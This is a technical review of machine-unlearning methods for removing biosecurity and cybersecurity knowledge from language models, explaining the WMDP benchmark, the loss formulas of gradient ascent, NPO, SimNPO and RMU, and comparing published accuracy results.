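# Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization for unlearning biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge

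## The hazardous-knowledge benchmark and how unlearning is scored on it

Machine unlearning means trying to remove specific content from a trained model while preserving everything else, without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, two common methods work by making chosen texts less likely. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's prediction error on those texts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler variant whose updates shrink as the texts become improbable. Much of the early work concerned private or copyrighted text. Since 2024, researchers have also tried to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They mostly measure success with an exam called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

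### Why developers want more than refusal

Developers already train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but this changes the models' replies without removing the underlying knowledge. A user can still get at it with the right wording (a "jailbreak"), and a customer can wear away the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the exam, that unlearning would help against both, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize systems that detect and divert sensitive prompts, because the information stays inside the model and new attacks can draw it out. These arguments assume that unlearning removes the knowledge and doesn't merely make it harder to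 reach, which is open to doubt.

Removing a field of knowledge differs from deleting one person's record or one book. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, contrast WMDP with two benchmarks for the second task: TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses books and news articles. In both, experimenters first fine-tune the model on the target text and then try to make it forget that text. They can judge the result by training another copy without the text and checking whether the unlearned model behaves like that copy. However, Fan and colleagues found that the extra fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, before any unlearning began. This makes damage from unlearning hard to distinguish from damage that was already there.

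In WMDP experiments, the model learned its virology during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a large part of the internet, rather than from data the researchers added. That knowledge came from an unknown number of documents that also teach things a medical student needs. Making a comparison copy would require repeating the pretraining without those documents, and no such copy exists for the off-the-shelf models in these studies. Without a model that the unlearned one should match, researchers use two exams, one on which the score should drop and one on which it should stay the same.

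### The questions

WMDP contains 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) and 408 on chemistry. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote them. Governments and the large AI companies had their own tests for dangerous capabilities, but these were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse, so outside researchers had no test they could use.

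The P in WMDP stands for "proxy", because a public set of questions on the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. The benchmark leaves out the most sensitive facts and asks about precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, the background a person would need before they could build a weapon. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack and include common tools for breaking into a system and keeping control of it. The authors dropped any question that domain experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

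The public questions are a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, so accuracy on the two should move together. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that they had filtered out as too sensitive to publish. They tested a model on these questions before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, but it comes from one small model, one subject and one unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal activations. It doesn't establish that the effects of gradient ascent or NPO would carry over to the sensitive questions equally well.

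Li and colleagues applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity. They considered the chemistry questions a useful measure of risk, but were less sure that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the loss in general ability. Most later work has covered the same two subjects, and some has covered only biology.

### The documents

All the methods train on two collections of text, not on the benchmark questions. The *forget set* contains material the model should unlearn, and the *retain set* contains material that represents everything it should keep. Each training step aims to make the model do badly on the forget set while staying close to normal on the retain set. A weight sets how much the second aim counts.

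Keeping the benchmark questions out of training matters for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalize, so that a limited sample of documents would be enough to remove a whole area of knowledge. Training on the questions might only teach a model to fail those questions. Second, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* explains, anyone who compiled the precise facts to be removed would create a file that others could leak or steal. Removing the whole topic is safer, but it also removes harmless knowledge.

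The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, that the question writers used as sources. The training text and the exam are therefore separate but closely related, so a good result on WMDP-Bio is weaker evidence about hazardous biology that appears in neither. The cybersecurity forget set comes from a search of GitHub, the code-sharing site, for terms connected with offensive techniques. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rated every passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacking systems, and only passages rated 9 or higher were kept. Mixtral was instructed to give lower ratings to text that discusses hacking without showing how to do it.

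The *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists about 24,500 documents in the biology forget corpus and about 1,000 in the cybersecurity one, although cybersecurity has more exam questions. A single experiment may use only a fraction of these documents. Fan and colleagues, working on biology, ran each method for 125 steps with four passages per step, so unlearning used at most 500 passages from the forget set per model.

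Li and colleagues also assembled a retain set for each subject. The biology set samples papers from across the field, leaving out everything in the forget set and using keywords to exclude the hazardous topics. The cybersecurity set comes from GitHub searches on ordinary computing subjects such as databases and operating systems. They ended up using Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of either set. Their method worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, because similar text tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. They released the subject-specific sets for others to try. Fan and colleagues also use Wikitext.

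Wikipedia articles on general subjects give the training process no information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work use the subject-specific sets to make unlearning more precise.

### The scores

The scoring program gives the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then one question, its four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Without having the model write anything, the program compares the scores the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and takes the highest as its answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Because small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's accuracy, Li and colleagues used a standard software package to keep the prompts identical.

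Random guessing scores 25% on average, so the goal of unlearning is 25% rather than 0%. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, since a model can only avoid the right answers consistently if it can still tell which ones they are. With 1,273 questions, random guessing scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases, so it makes little sense to rank a method that reaches 26% below one that reaches 24%.

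The floor also affects how to interpret a drop in accuracy. If a model knows the answers to some of the questions and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 64% means it knows about 52% of the answers, because guessing supplies the other 12 points. An accuracy of 44% means it knows only about 25%. A model that starts at 44% therefore has far less knowledge to lose, and its fall to chance is a smaller achievement than a fall from 64%.

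Researchers use MMLU to measure what other knowledge the model has lost. It covers 57 subjects, from law to college mathematics, and has the same four-option format, so random guessing again scores about 25%. The invented scores below illustrate why neither test is enough by itself.

| Invented model | WMDP-Bio (should fall) | MMLU (should hold) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64% | 58% |
| Model A | 25% | 26% |
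| Model B | 61% | 57% |
| Model C | 29% | 56% |

Model A has the best WMDP-Bio score, but it is useless because it now guesses on law and mathematics as well. Filling the model with random numbers would give the same result. Model B has the best MMLU score but has forgotten almost nothing. Only Model C does roughly what a developer would want. Real comparisons are seldom this easy. If a Model D scored 25% on WMDP-Bio and 50% on MMLU, somebody would have to decide whether removing four more points of hazardous knowledge than Model C justifies losing six more points of general knowledge, and the benchmark doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Most methods also have settings that trade one score against the other, so a method's position in a table depends partly on how its user tuned it.

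MMLU can also fail to reveal damage concentrated in a few subjects, because its overall score is an average over many. If every subject counted equally, losing 30 points on each of two subjects and nothing on the other 55 would lower a model's overall score by about one point.

Li and colleagues point out that the multiple-choice format gives a memorized fact the same credit as real understanding, and that many biology questions come from open papers that were probably in the models' training data. A correct letter also doesn't show that the model would give useful help to someone planning an attack. Fan and colleagues raise the opposite problem, which matters more for unlearning. A wrong letter may mean that the knowledge is gone, that the order in which the model ranks the four options has changed, or that the model can no longer produce sensible text. The scoring program always gets a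 letter, even from a model that would otherwise generate gibberish.

### Versions of the benchmark paper

The WMDP paper exists in several versions, and their figures conflict. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, described a first release with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The revised paper has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. The 2024 conference text of *The WMDP Benchmark* has the same question count and method as the revised paper. The WMDP figures below come from the revised paper's main results unless they are from another study.

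The reported starting scores also vary. The usual test model is Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. Before any unlearning, it scores 63.7% on biology, 44.0% on cybersecurity and 58.1% on MMLU in the main results of the revised paper by Li and colleagues. An appendix table that still uses the name CUT lists 65.5%, 42.9% and 58.5%. Yang and colleagues, who also score unlearning by WMDP accuracy against MMLU, report 64.6%, 39.2% and 58.5% for the same model. Their baseline cybersecurity score is almost five points below the one in Li and colleagues' main results, a quarter of the distance from 44.0% to chance. It is therefore safest to compare a method with the baseline from the same study.

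### API users and people who hold the weights

How much protection a low score indicates depends on what the attacker can do with the model. Li and colleagues considered a user with API access, who sends prompts to a company's servers and gets back text, perhaps with the model's scores for each piece of it. This user cannot directly access the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If the company also sells fine-tuning, a customer can change the weights indirectly, but the company can repeat the unlearning step just before deploying the customer's version. Li and colleagues add that the company could give approved users, such as researchers working on defenses, the complete model after verifying their identity.

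A person who has downloaded the weights faces none of these controls and can fine-tune the model on any text, or read and edit its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a user can "trivially" put the removed information back, and they place this case outside the threat their method addresses. They still see some value in unlearning before public release, since it would stop people from misusing the unmodified model.

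Tests with hostile prompts are therefore relevant to both kinds of user, while tests with fine-tuning are relevant mainly to open-weight models and to any company that sells fine-tuning without repeating the unlearning afterwards.

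## How gradient ascent, NPO and representation scrambling change a model

Unlearning methods differ mainly in their *loss*, the number that training minimizes. Each loss can be written as a one-line formula, and many of a method's later successes and failures follow from it.

### A loss with two parts

Fan and colleagues use one general form for the methods they compare:

Total loss = F + λR

F is the forget loss, computed on forget-set text, and R is the retain loss, computed on retain-set text. The coefficient λ (lambda), which is zero or larger, sets how much R counts. Fan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

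Gradient ascent (GA), GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and their variants are *likelihood-lowering methods*, which build F from the probability that the model assigns to a text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is p, the probability of the whole text. Because p is very small for any long text, the formulas use its natural logarithm, log p, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities and is measured in nats. If every token becomes about 5% less likely, log p falls by 0.05 nats per token.

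The usual retain loss for these methods is −log p on retain-set text, the same loss as in pretraining. F and R are both averages over the texts in their sets.

### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

The forget loss of GA is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed:

F = log p

When λ is zero, this loss is plain GA, and with the retain loss added it is GradDiff. The ordinary loss, −log p, can't fall below zero because p can't exceed 1. The reversed loss, log p, is zero when p is 1 and about −230 when p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further, however improbable the text becomes.

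Gradient ascent (GA) pushes harder on a token as the token's probability falls. A model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability q, the gradient of log q with respect to that token's own score is 1 − q. This gradient is 0.1 when q is 0.9, but 0.999 once GA has driven q down to 0.001.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general ability quickly drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. On the smallest TOFU task, forgetting 1% of the invented authors, GA forgot best at the sixth gradient step and then became drastically worse. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied between tasks, and they found no pattern.

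### NPO is gradient ascent with a brake

Zhang and colleagues adapted NPO from direct preference optimization, which trains chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every forget-set text as a rejected one. It also needs a frozen copy of the original model. If p₀ is the probability of the text under that copy, the forget loss is

F = (2/β) log(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)ᵝ

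The setting β (beta) is a positive number. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 1. As the text becomes less likely, r and F both fall towards zero, and F can't go below it.

The gradient takes two steps to derive. Since r equals exp(β(log p − log p₀)) and p₀ is fixed, the gradient of r is βr times the gradient of log p. The gradient of log(1 + r) is the gradient of r divided by 1 + r. After multiplying by 2/β, the β outside the ratio cancels:

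Gradient of F = [2r/(1 + r)] × gradient of log p

The second factor is the gradient of GA, so NPO is GA with a weight on each text. The weight is 1 at the first step, 0.5 when r has fallen to one third, and close to zero when the text is far less likely than it was originally.

The value of β determines how soon NPO slows its updates. For any fixed p, r approaches 1 as β approaches zero, so the weight also approaches 1 and NPO's update approaches GA's. Zhang and colleagues prove that the NPO loss minus a constant also approaches the GA loss.

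Like GA, NPO doesn't specify what the model should predict instead. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so whatever one token loses goes to others. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether NPO still pushes a model consistently towards the same answers. They ran it on TOFU with two small Llama models, collected the final models' answers, and went back to earlier checkpoints. They found that NPO's updates made those answers more likely throughout training. NPO therefore seems to steer a model towards particular new answers that nobody chose.

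### Why the length of the forget text matters

The ratio p/p₀ is computed over the whole text, so small changes per token add up. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of every token has fallen by 0.05 nats. A 5-token answer has lost 0.25 nats in total, so r is about 0.975 and the weight is about 0.99. A 1,000-token paper has lost 50 nats, so r is about 0.0067 and the weight is about 0.013. NPO therefore still trains against the short answer almost as strongly as GA would, but barely trains against the paper.

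| Forget text, each token down 0.05 nats | β | Weight with summed log-likelihoods | Weight with averaged log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-token answer | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 512-token passage | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.998 |
| 1,000-token paper | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.998 |
| 1,000-token paper | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.000 |

Researchers developed NPO on TOFU, where the forget set consists of short answers to questions, and then applied it to much longer passages from scientific papers. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) describes cutting the WMDP biology papers into passages of 1,024 tokens for NPO. With β at 0.1, the weight on such a passage halves once its tokens have become about 1% less likely on average. The weight on a 5-token answer halves only when each token has become nine times less likely. The bottom two rows of the table span the range of β that Fan and colleagues searched on WMDP,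 0.01 to 0.1. Depending on β, NPO can be close to GA or nearly inactive on the same passage.

The brake also doesn't depend on where in the text the loss occurred. A paper's log-probability can fall by 50 nats because a thousand ordinary words each became slightly less likely, while the few tokens that carry a dangerous detail barely changed. NPO would then stop lowering the probability of those tokens too. *CALIBURN* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticizes both NPO and SimNPO for applying one weight to the entire sequence.

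All this assumes that the program sums log-likelihoods over the text, as the published NPO formulas do. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes an implementation that compares log-probabilities for whole sequences, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that the size of NPO's update can vary with sequence length. But a study's code may differ from the published formula. The standard loss function in PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use, returns an average over tokens, and using that average in NPO gives the last column of the table. Averaging over 1,000 tokens has the same effect on r as dividing β by 1,000, so a reported β is hard to interpret unless the study also says whether it summed or averaged.

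### SimNPO drops the original model

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to NPO's comparison with the original model. NPO's gradient weights all start near 1, so it resembles GA in the early steps, when it can already damage the model. They also found that NPO's effectiveness varied with text length. On TOFU, its forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half. Forget quality is a p-value from comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, and higher is better.

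Their alternative, SimNPO, removes p₀ and divides by n, the number of tokens:

F = (2/β) log(1 + s), where s = p^(β/n)

The full version has an extra margin setting, normally zero. The gradient is the GA gradient times [2s/(1 + s)]/n. The definition includes averaging; *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, averages over the answer tokens only.

With a small β, this brake hardly works. If unlearning reduces a typical token's probability from 0.4 to 0.0001, the factor 2s/(1 + s) falls only from 0.95 to 0.57 at a β of 0.1. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes GA divided by text length, and if all the passages are equally long, the division only changes the balance between F and R. Fan and colleagues also searched β between 0.01 and 0.1 for SimNPO, so their version on WMDP should behave rather like GradDiff.

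F still has a lower bound of zero, but nothing in it keeps the model close to the original. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model trained with SimNPO often drifts far from the original and loses a lot of general ability, even with a retain loss.

### The 2024 divergence theorem

The main theoretical argument for NPO is a theorem by Zhang and colleagues about how quickly GA and NPO carry a model away from its starting point. They proved it for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible labels, and not for a language model. The proof assumes that

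- the forget set has no more examples than the inputs have dimensions, and no example is a combination of the others;
- the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, which means that they have almost nothing in common;
- the inputs and the starting weights are limited in size;
- training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size (at most 1 for NPO) and no retain loss.

Under these conditions, the distance after t steps grows in proportion to t for GA, but only logarithmically for NPO. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies GA's distance by roughly ten. Once the early phase is over, the same increase in steps adds about as much to NPO's distance as going from 10 steps to 100 did.

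The theorem helps explain why NPO was much more stable than GA on TOFU. But its "distance" is only the change in the classifier's scores on the forget examples, so it doesn't limit the damage to anything else. It also relies on the examples having almost nothing in common, which is a poor description of virology papers. And because a logarithm grows without limit, NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. On WMDP, NPO does collapse without a retain loss.

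Zhang and colleagues found that, on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved general ability, as expected, but also improved forget quality. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse again.

### Measuring the damage step by step

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning in real language models using the *G-effect*, which is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's prediction error on some chosen text. If the G-effect is negative, the next unlearning step will tend to increase the error on that text. A good method would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on everything else.

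They computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B over about 60 steps of unlearning 5% of TOFU. Under GA, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on retained data fell by a similar or greater amount. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, GA could still remove more targeted knowledge than it damaged retained knowledge. The harm was greatest in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge.

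NPO removed far less knowledge than GA and did far less damage to retained data. With β set to 1 or 2, the removal outweighed the damage. NPO tended to give more weight to examples that could be unlearned without hurting retained data, but those examples also contributed less to forgetting. It also mistakenly gave fairly large weights to some of the most damaging examples. Both GA and NPO harmed retained data when used with their forget loss alone.

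The G-effect is a first-order approximation that is reliable only for small changes. The optimizer also rescales gradients before applying them, so the raw sizes exaggerate how differently GA and NPO move the weights. Comparing removal with damage within one method is therefore more informative. All the experiments used TOFU, not WMDP.

Wang and colleagues trace GA's excesses to a factor of 1/q, which appears when the gradient of log q for a token is written as 1/q times the gradient of q. In their run this factor passed 10¹⁷ around step 30. That number overstates the force, because the gradient of q itself shrinks along with q and largely cancels it, leaving the steady push described earlier. Still, a push that never fades is a real problem, and they propose two remedies that weight each token separately:

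- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's log q by q^α, where α (alpha) is a positive setting. The push fades as the token becomes unlikely. At α = 0, WGA is ordinary GA.
- Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies the weight 2r/(1 + r) to each token, using that token's own probability ratio. With β at 4, a token that has become half as likely gets a weight of 0.12, while a token that hasn't changed keeps a weight of 1.

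In both cases the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. The table lists their results for forgetting 5% of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. Every method also penalized changes to the model's predictions on retained text. Extraction strength measures how easily the original answers can still be drawn out of the model.

| Method | General utility (higher is better) | Extraction strength on forget set (lower is better) | Log of forget quality (nearer zero is better) |
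|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 0.77 | −32.1 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.08 | −10.0 |
| WGA | 0.64 | 0.01 | −16.3 |
| TNPO | 0.63 | 0.02 | −32.1 |

WGA and TNPO score very well on the first two measures. On the third, which compares each model with one that never saw the texts, TNPO is no better than the original model and NPO scores best. Wang and colleagues think the first two measures matter more in practice but acknowledge that they conflict with the third. They also found the token weights hard to interpret. For example, in a sentence about a literary prize, TNPO gave low weights to parts of the prize's name and a fairly high one to the word "his".

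WGA may not transfer well to WMDP because it puts the most weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. In TOFU, these include the facts to be forgotten, because the experimenters had just trained the model on them. In a virology paper from PubMed, the most predictable tokens are probably word endings and grammar. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead trains a separate scorer to rate how relevant each token is to forgetting, then puts those scores inside NPO's probability ratio.

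### Why a whole field is harder to remove than a set of facts

For GA, the G-effect on a harmless text is the negative dot product of that text's likelihood gradient and the forget text's. The G-effect is near zero if the texts have nothing in common. The more alike they are, the closer the damage to the harmless text comes to the intended damage to the forget text. Few harmless texts resemble an invented author's biography, but many resemble a paper on a dangerous virus, including textbook chapters and vaccine studies.

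Much of the WMDP biology forget set reads like ordinary medical writing. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang et al., 2025) reproduces passages from it, including one about bacteria in urine samples and antibiotic resistance and another about using adenoviruses to deliver vaccines. GA lowers the probability of every word in such passages, including "pathogen", "clinical" and "the". Training on a retain set of general Wikipedia articles can restore the probability of "the" but not of the medical terms.

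Pal and colleagues also found that the forget set is highly repetitive. Using only 30 of the 600 documents, chosen at random, gave NPO and RMU roughly the same effect on WMDP as the full set, provided that training went over them about twenty times. They then had a language model pick out the keywords from such samples and ran RMU on the keywords alone, which achieved most of the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy. This suggests that unlearning may be responding to biomedical vocabulary more than to dangerous knowledge, and harmless texts use the same vocabulary.

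### RMU works on the inside of the model

RMU doesn't use the probability of the text at all. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer and a fixed random vector u. If h is the activation vector for a token at that layer, and h₀ is the vector that the original model would produce, the two losses are

F = average of ‖h − cu‖² over the forget-set tokens

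R = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain-set tokens

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training pulls the activations on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while holding those on other text where they were. In the original version by Li and colleagues, training changes weights in only three neighboring layers. The later layers stay the same but receive scrambled input.

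Unlike GA, RMU has a fixed target, because F reaches its minimum of zero when h equals cu, and its gradient shrinks as h gets closer. RMU also applies no weight to the text as a whole, so its updates don't vanish on long passages. But the overlap between hazardous and harmless biology is a problem for RMU too, because the edited layers must distinguish the two based on the words in the input.

Wang and colleagues found little advantage for RMU on TOFU. Its forget loss damaged performance on retained data about as much as it removed the target, and results varied a lot with the choice of layer and of c. On WMDP, by contrast, Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU had different effects on the scores Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives to the letters A to D on hazardous questions. NPO pushed all four scores to similarly low values, far below those of the nonsense tokens the model now generated. RMU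 changed the letters' ranking but left their scores closer to the original ones.

### Predictions

The formulas don't establish how much any method will remove, but they do lead to expectations that experiments can check:

- GradDiff should have only a narrow range of settings in which WMDP accuracy falls to chance and MMLU survives. NPO should have a wider one, and its advantage should depend on β and on the retain loss.
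- Cutting the same papers into shorter passages should make NPO act more like GA. If passage length makes no difference, the code is probably averaging.
- At a β of 0.1 or less, SimNPO should give results close to those of a well-tuned GradDiff.
- Both families should do more harm to ordinary virology and medicine than to law or history, and a Wikipedia retain set shouldn't prevent it.
- Likelihood-lowering methods act directly on the probabilities from which a model writes, so they should harm free writing more than multiple-choice accuracy. RMU should do less harm of this kind on unrelated topics.
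- RMU leaves the later layers untouched, so any knowledge stored there should return once someone repairs the scrambled activations. Likelihood-lowering methods can alter every layer, but a model can also make a text improbable by suppressing its words at the last moment, and a little fine-tuning might then undo the change. None of these losses measures whether the facts are still in the weights, so only attempts to recover them can settle the matter.

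## Accuracy on hazardous questions and on general multiple-choice tests

Researchers have repeatedly used NPO to lower WMDP-Bio accuracy to between 25% and 30%, close to random guessing. The reported loss in general accuracy varies much more. On Zephyr-7B, one NPO model lost 6 points on MMLU and another lost 16. RMU usually lowers MMLU accuracy less than NPO does.

### The first baselines

In the first version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues compared four methods on Zephyr-7B, including their own, CUT, the forerunner of RMU. Both CUT and RMU shift the model's activations on hazardous text. Li and colleagues found the direction for CUT by comparing the activations on prompts that call the model a novice in a hazardous subject with those on prompts that call it an expert, whereas RMU uses a random direction.

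The other three methods came from earlier work. LLMU combines GA with training the model to give random answers, and penalizes changes to its predictions on harmless text. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

LLMU lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 59.5% on WMDP-Bio and from 58.5% to 45.2% on MMLU. Since guessing scores 25% on both tests, LLMU removed 15% of the original model's above-chance accuracy on WMDP-Bio and 40% on MMLU, so it damaged general knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio and MMLU was 45.2% and 53.7% after SCRUB, 55.2% and 41.5% after SSD, and 29.3% and 57.0% after CUT.

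These results are a weak test of GA, even though they made it look hopeless for unlearning hazardous knowledge. LLMU normally stops once the loss on the forget set reaches a chosen maximum, but Li and colleagues dropped this rule and trained for a fixed 500, 750 or 1,000 steps. The rule is important because GA has no stopping point of its own. They also cut every training sample to 200 characters, about two lines of text. They did tune LLMU, though, over a grid of four learning rates, three step counts and three weights on the forget loss (36 combinations).

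The paper's figures for SCRUB also conflict. A more detailed table lists 43.4% on WMDP-Bio and 51.9% on MMLU, with a conversational fluency score of 1.43 instead of 7.09. The two rows probably describe models with different settings.

### NPO trained on machine-written questions

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) were among the first to apply NPO to WMDP, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They also used Zephyr-7B. In their pilot experiments, plain NPO quickly diverged and the model did badly on general questions, so they added a retain loss.

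They trained on multiple-choice questions rather than on the papers themselves. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about ten four-option questions per WMDP document, for a total of roughly 10,000 from each collection. For biology, they gave it only the abstracts. They then used NPO to make the correct letter and its text less likely. The retain loss used questions on harmless biology, mixed with ordinary chat conversations. After a "limited" search, they chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a β of 0.05, a retain weight of 0.5 and three passes over the data.

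NPO lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.4% to 29.5% and MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. RMU lowered them to 29.9% and 57.1%, respectively. The difference on WMDP-Bio is about five questions out of 1,273, so the two methods performed about equally on that test, but NPO lowered MMLU accuracy by six points and RMU by only one.

Each method had an advantage in this comparison. RMU's inventors had tuned and released the RMU model, while Łucki and colleagues had to find settings for NPO themselves. But the RMU model had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, whereas Łucki and colleagues trained a separate NPO model for each subject, which should have made it easier for NPO to preserve everything else.

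NPO barely slows its updates on short answers, so here it probably behaved much like GA. The training questions also closely resembled the WMDP exam, with the same opening line, lettered options and collection of source papers. This similarity brings back some of the risk that a model merely learns to fail the exam, which Li and colleagues had tried to avoid.

Łucki and colleagues also used the same kind of questions with direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Zephyr to refuse, which is ordinary safety training rather than unlearning. This model scored 27.9% on WMDP-Bio, lower than NPO or RMU, and 49.7% on MMLU. The rejected answers began with the correct letter, so the training probably made that letter less likely too. A low WMDP-Bio score therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or learned not to choose the correct letter.

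### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues make a much wider comparison, covering twelve methods. Five are GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two variants of NPO designed to resist relearning. Another four, including RMU, scramble the model's representations, and the other three train the model to refuse or to answer like a novice.

The main test model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. Fan and colleagues ran NPO on plain text about biosecurity, not on questions. They tuned the learning rate (between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵), the retain weight and β.

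NPO scored 28% on WMDP-Bio and 46% on MMLU, while RMU scored 27% and 60%. Fan and colleagues plotted the original model's scores on a chart without printing the numbers. In the closest printed figures, from *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured 69.1% on WMDP-Bio and 60.1% on MMLU for Llama-3-8B. They don't specify whether this was the Instruct version, so the comparison is approximate. If their figures apply, RMU barely lowered the MMLU score, while NPO lowered it by about 14 points, or 40% of the original model's margin above chance.

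Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe NPO's performance on general multiple-choice tests as comparable to that of the representation-scrambling methods. That description is hard to reconcile with the gap between 46% and 60%. Their measure also includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Including these tests may have made the gap look smaller.

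In the same comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, NPO scored 36% on WMDP-Bio and 72% on MMLU, and RMU scored 32% and 76%. The gap between the methods on MMLU shrank from 14 points to 4, but neither method brought WMDP-Bio down to chance. Gentler unlearning may explain both the smaller gap and the higher WMDP-Bio scores. The results table doesn't include the original Qwen model, so it can't be used to estimate how much either method lowered accuracy.

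Fan and colleagues also ranked all twelve methods on a combination of multiple-choice and free-form tests. RMU did best overall, and SimNPO did best among the likelihood-lowering methods. RMU's ranking is more credible because two of the researchers, Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu, helped invent SimNPO and had no obvious reason to favor RMU.

GradDiff can score about the same as NPO, even though it has no mechanism for weakening gradient ascent as forgetting proceeds. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) lists a GradDiff version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 27.4% on WMDP-Bio and 45.6% on tinyMMLU. NPO's scores are 28% and 46%. But tinyMMLU is an abridged test of only 100 questions, so its score could easily be several points off. One good result also doesn't show how hard it was to find the right settings, and the formulas suggest that they should be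 easier to find for NPO.

### A comparison with the opposite result

Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Zephyr, they downloaded models that other researchers had already unlearned with RMU, NPO and SimNPO. For Llama, they ran these three methods themselves.

On Llama, NPO preserved more general knowledge than RMU. NPO scored 29.5% on WMDP-Bio and 49.0% on MMLU, while RMU scored 25.0% and 40.2%. The NPO scores are within about three points of those Fan and colleagues found, but RMU's MMLU score is 20 points lower than theirs.

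The settings may explain RMU's poor result. Diamant and colleagues set a parameter called α to 5. Li and colleagues use α for the weight on the retain loss, and they set it to 5,000 for CUT on Zephyr-7B. If α means the same thing in both studies, RMU may have done too little to protect Llama's general knowledge. This is uncertain, because Diamant and colleagues call α the "intervention strength" and the right value varies a lot between models. Li and colleagues used only 7 on the larger Yi-34B, which lost about four points on MMLU.

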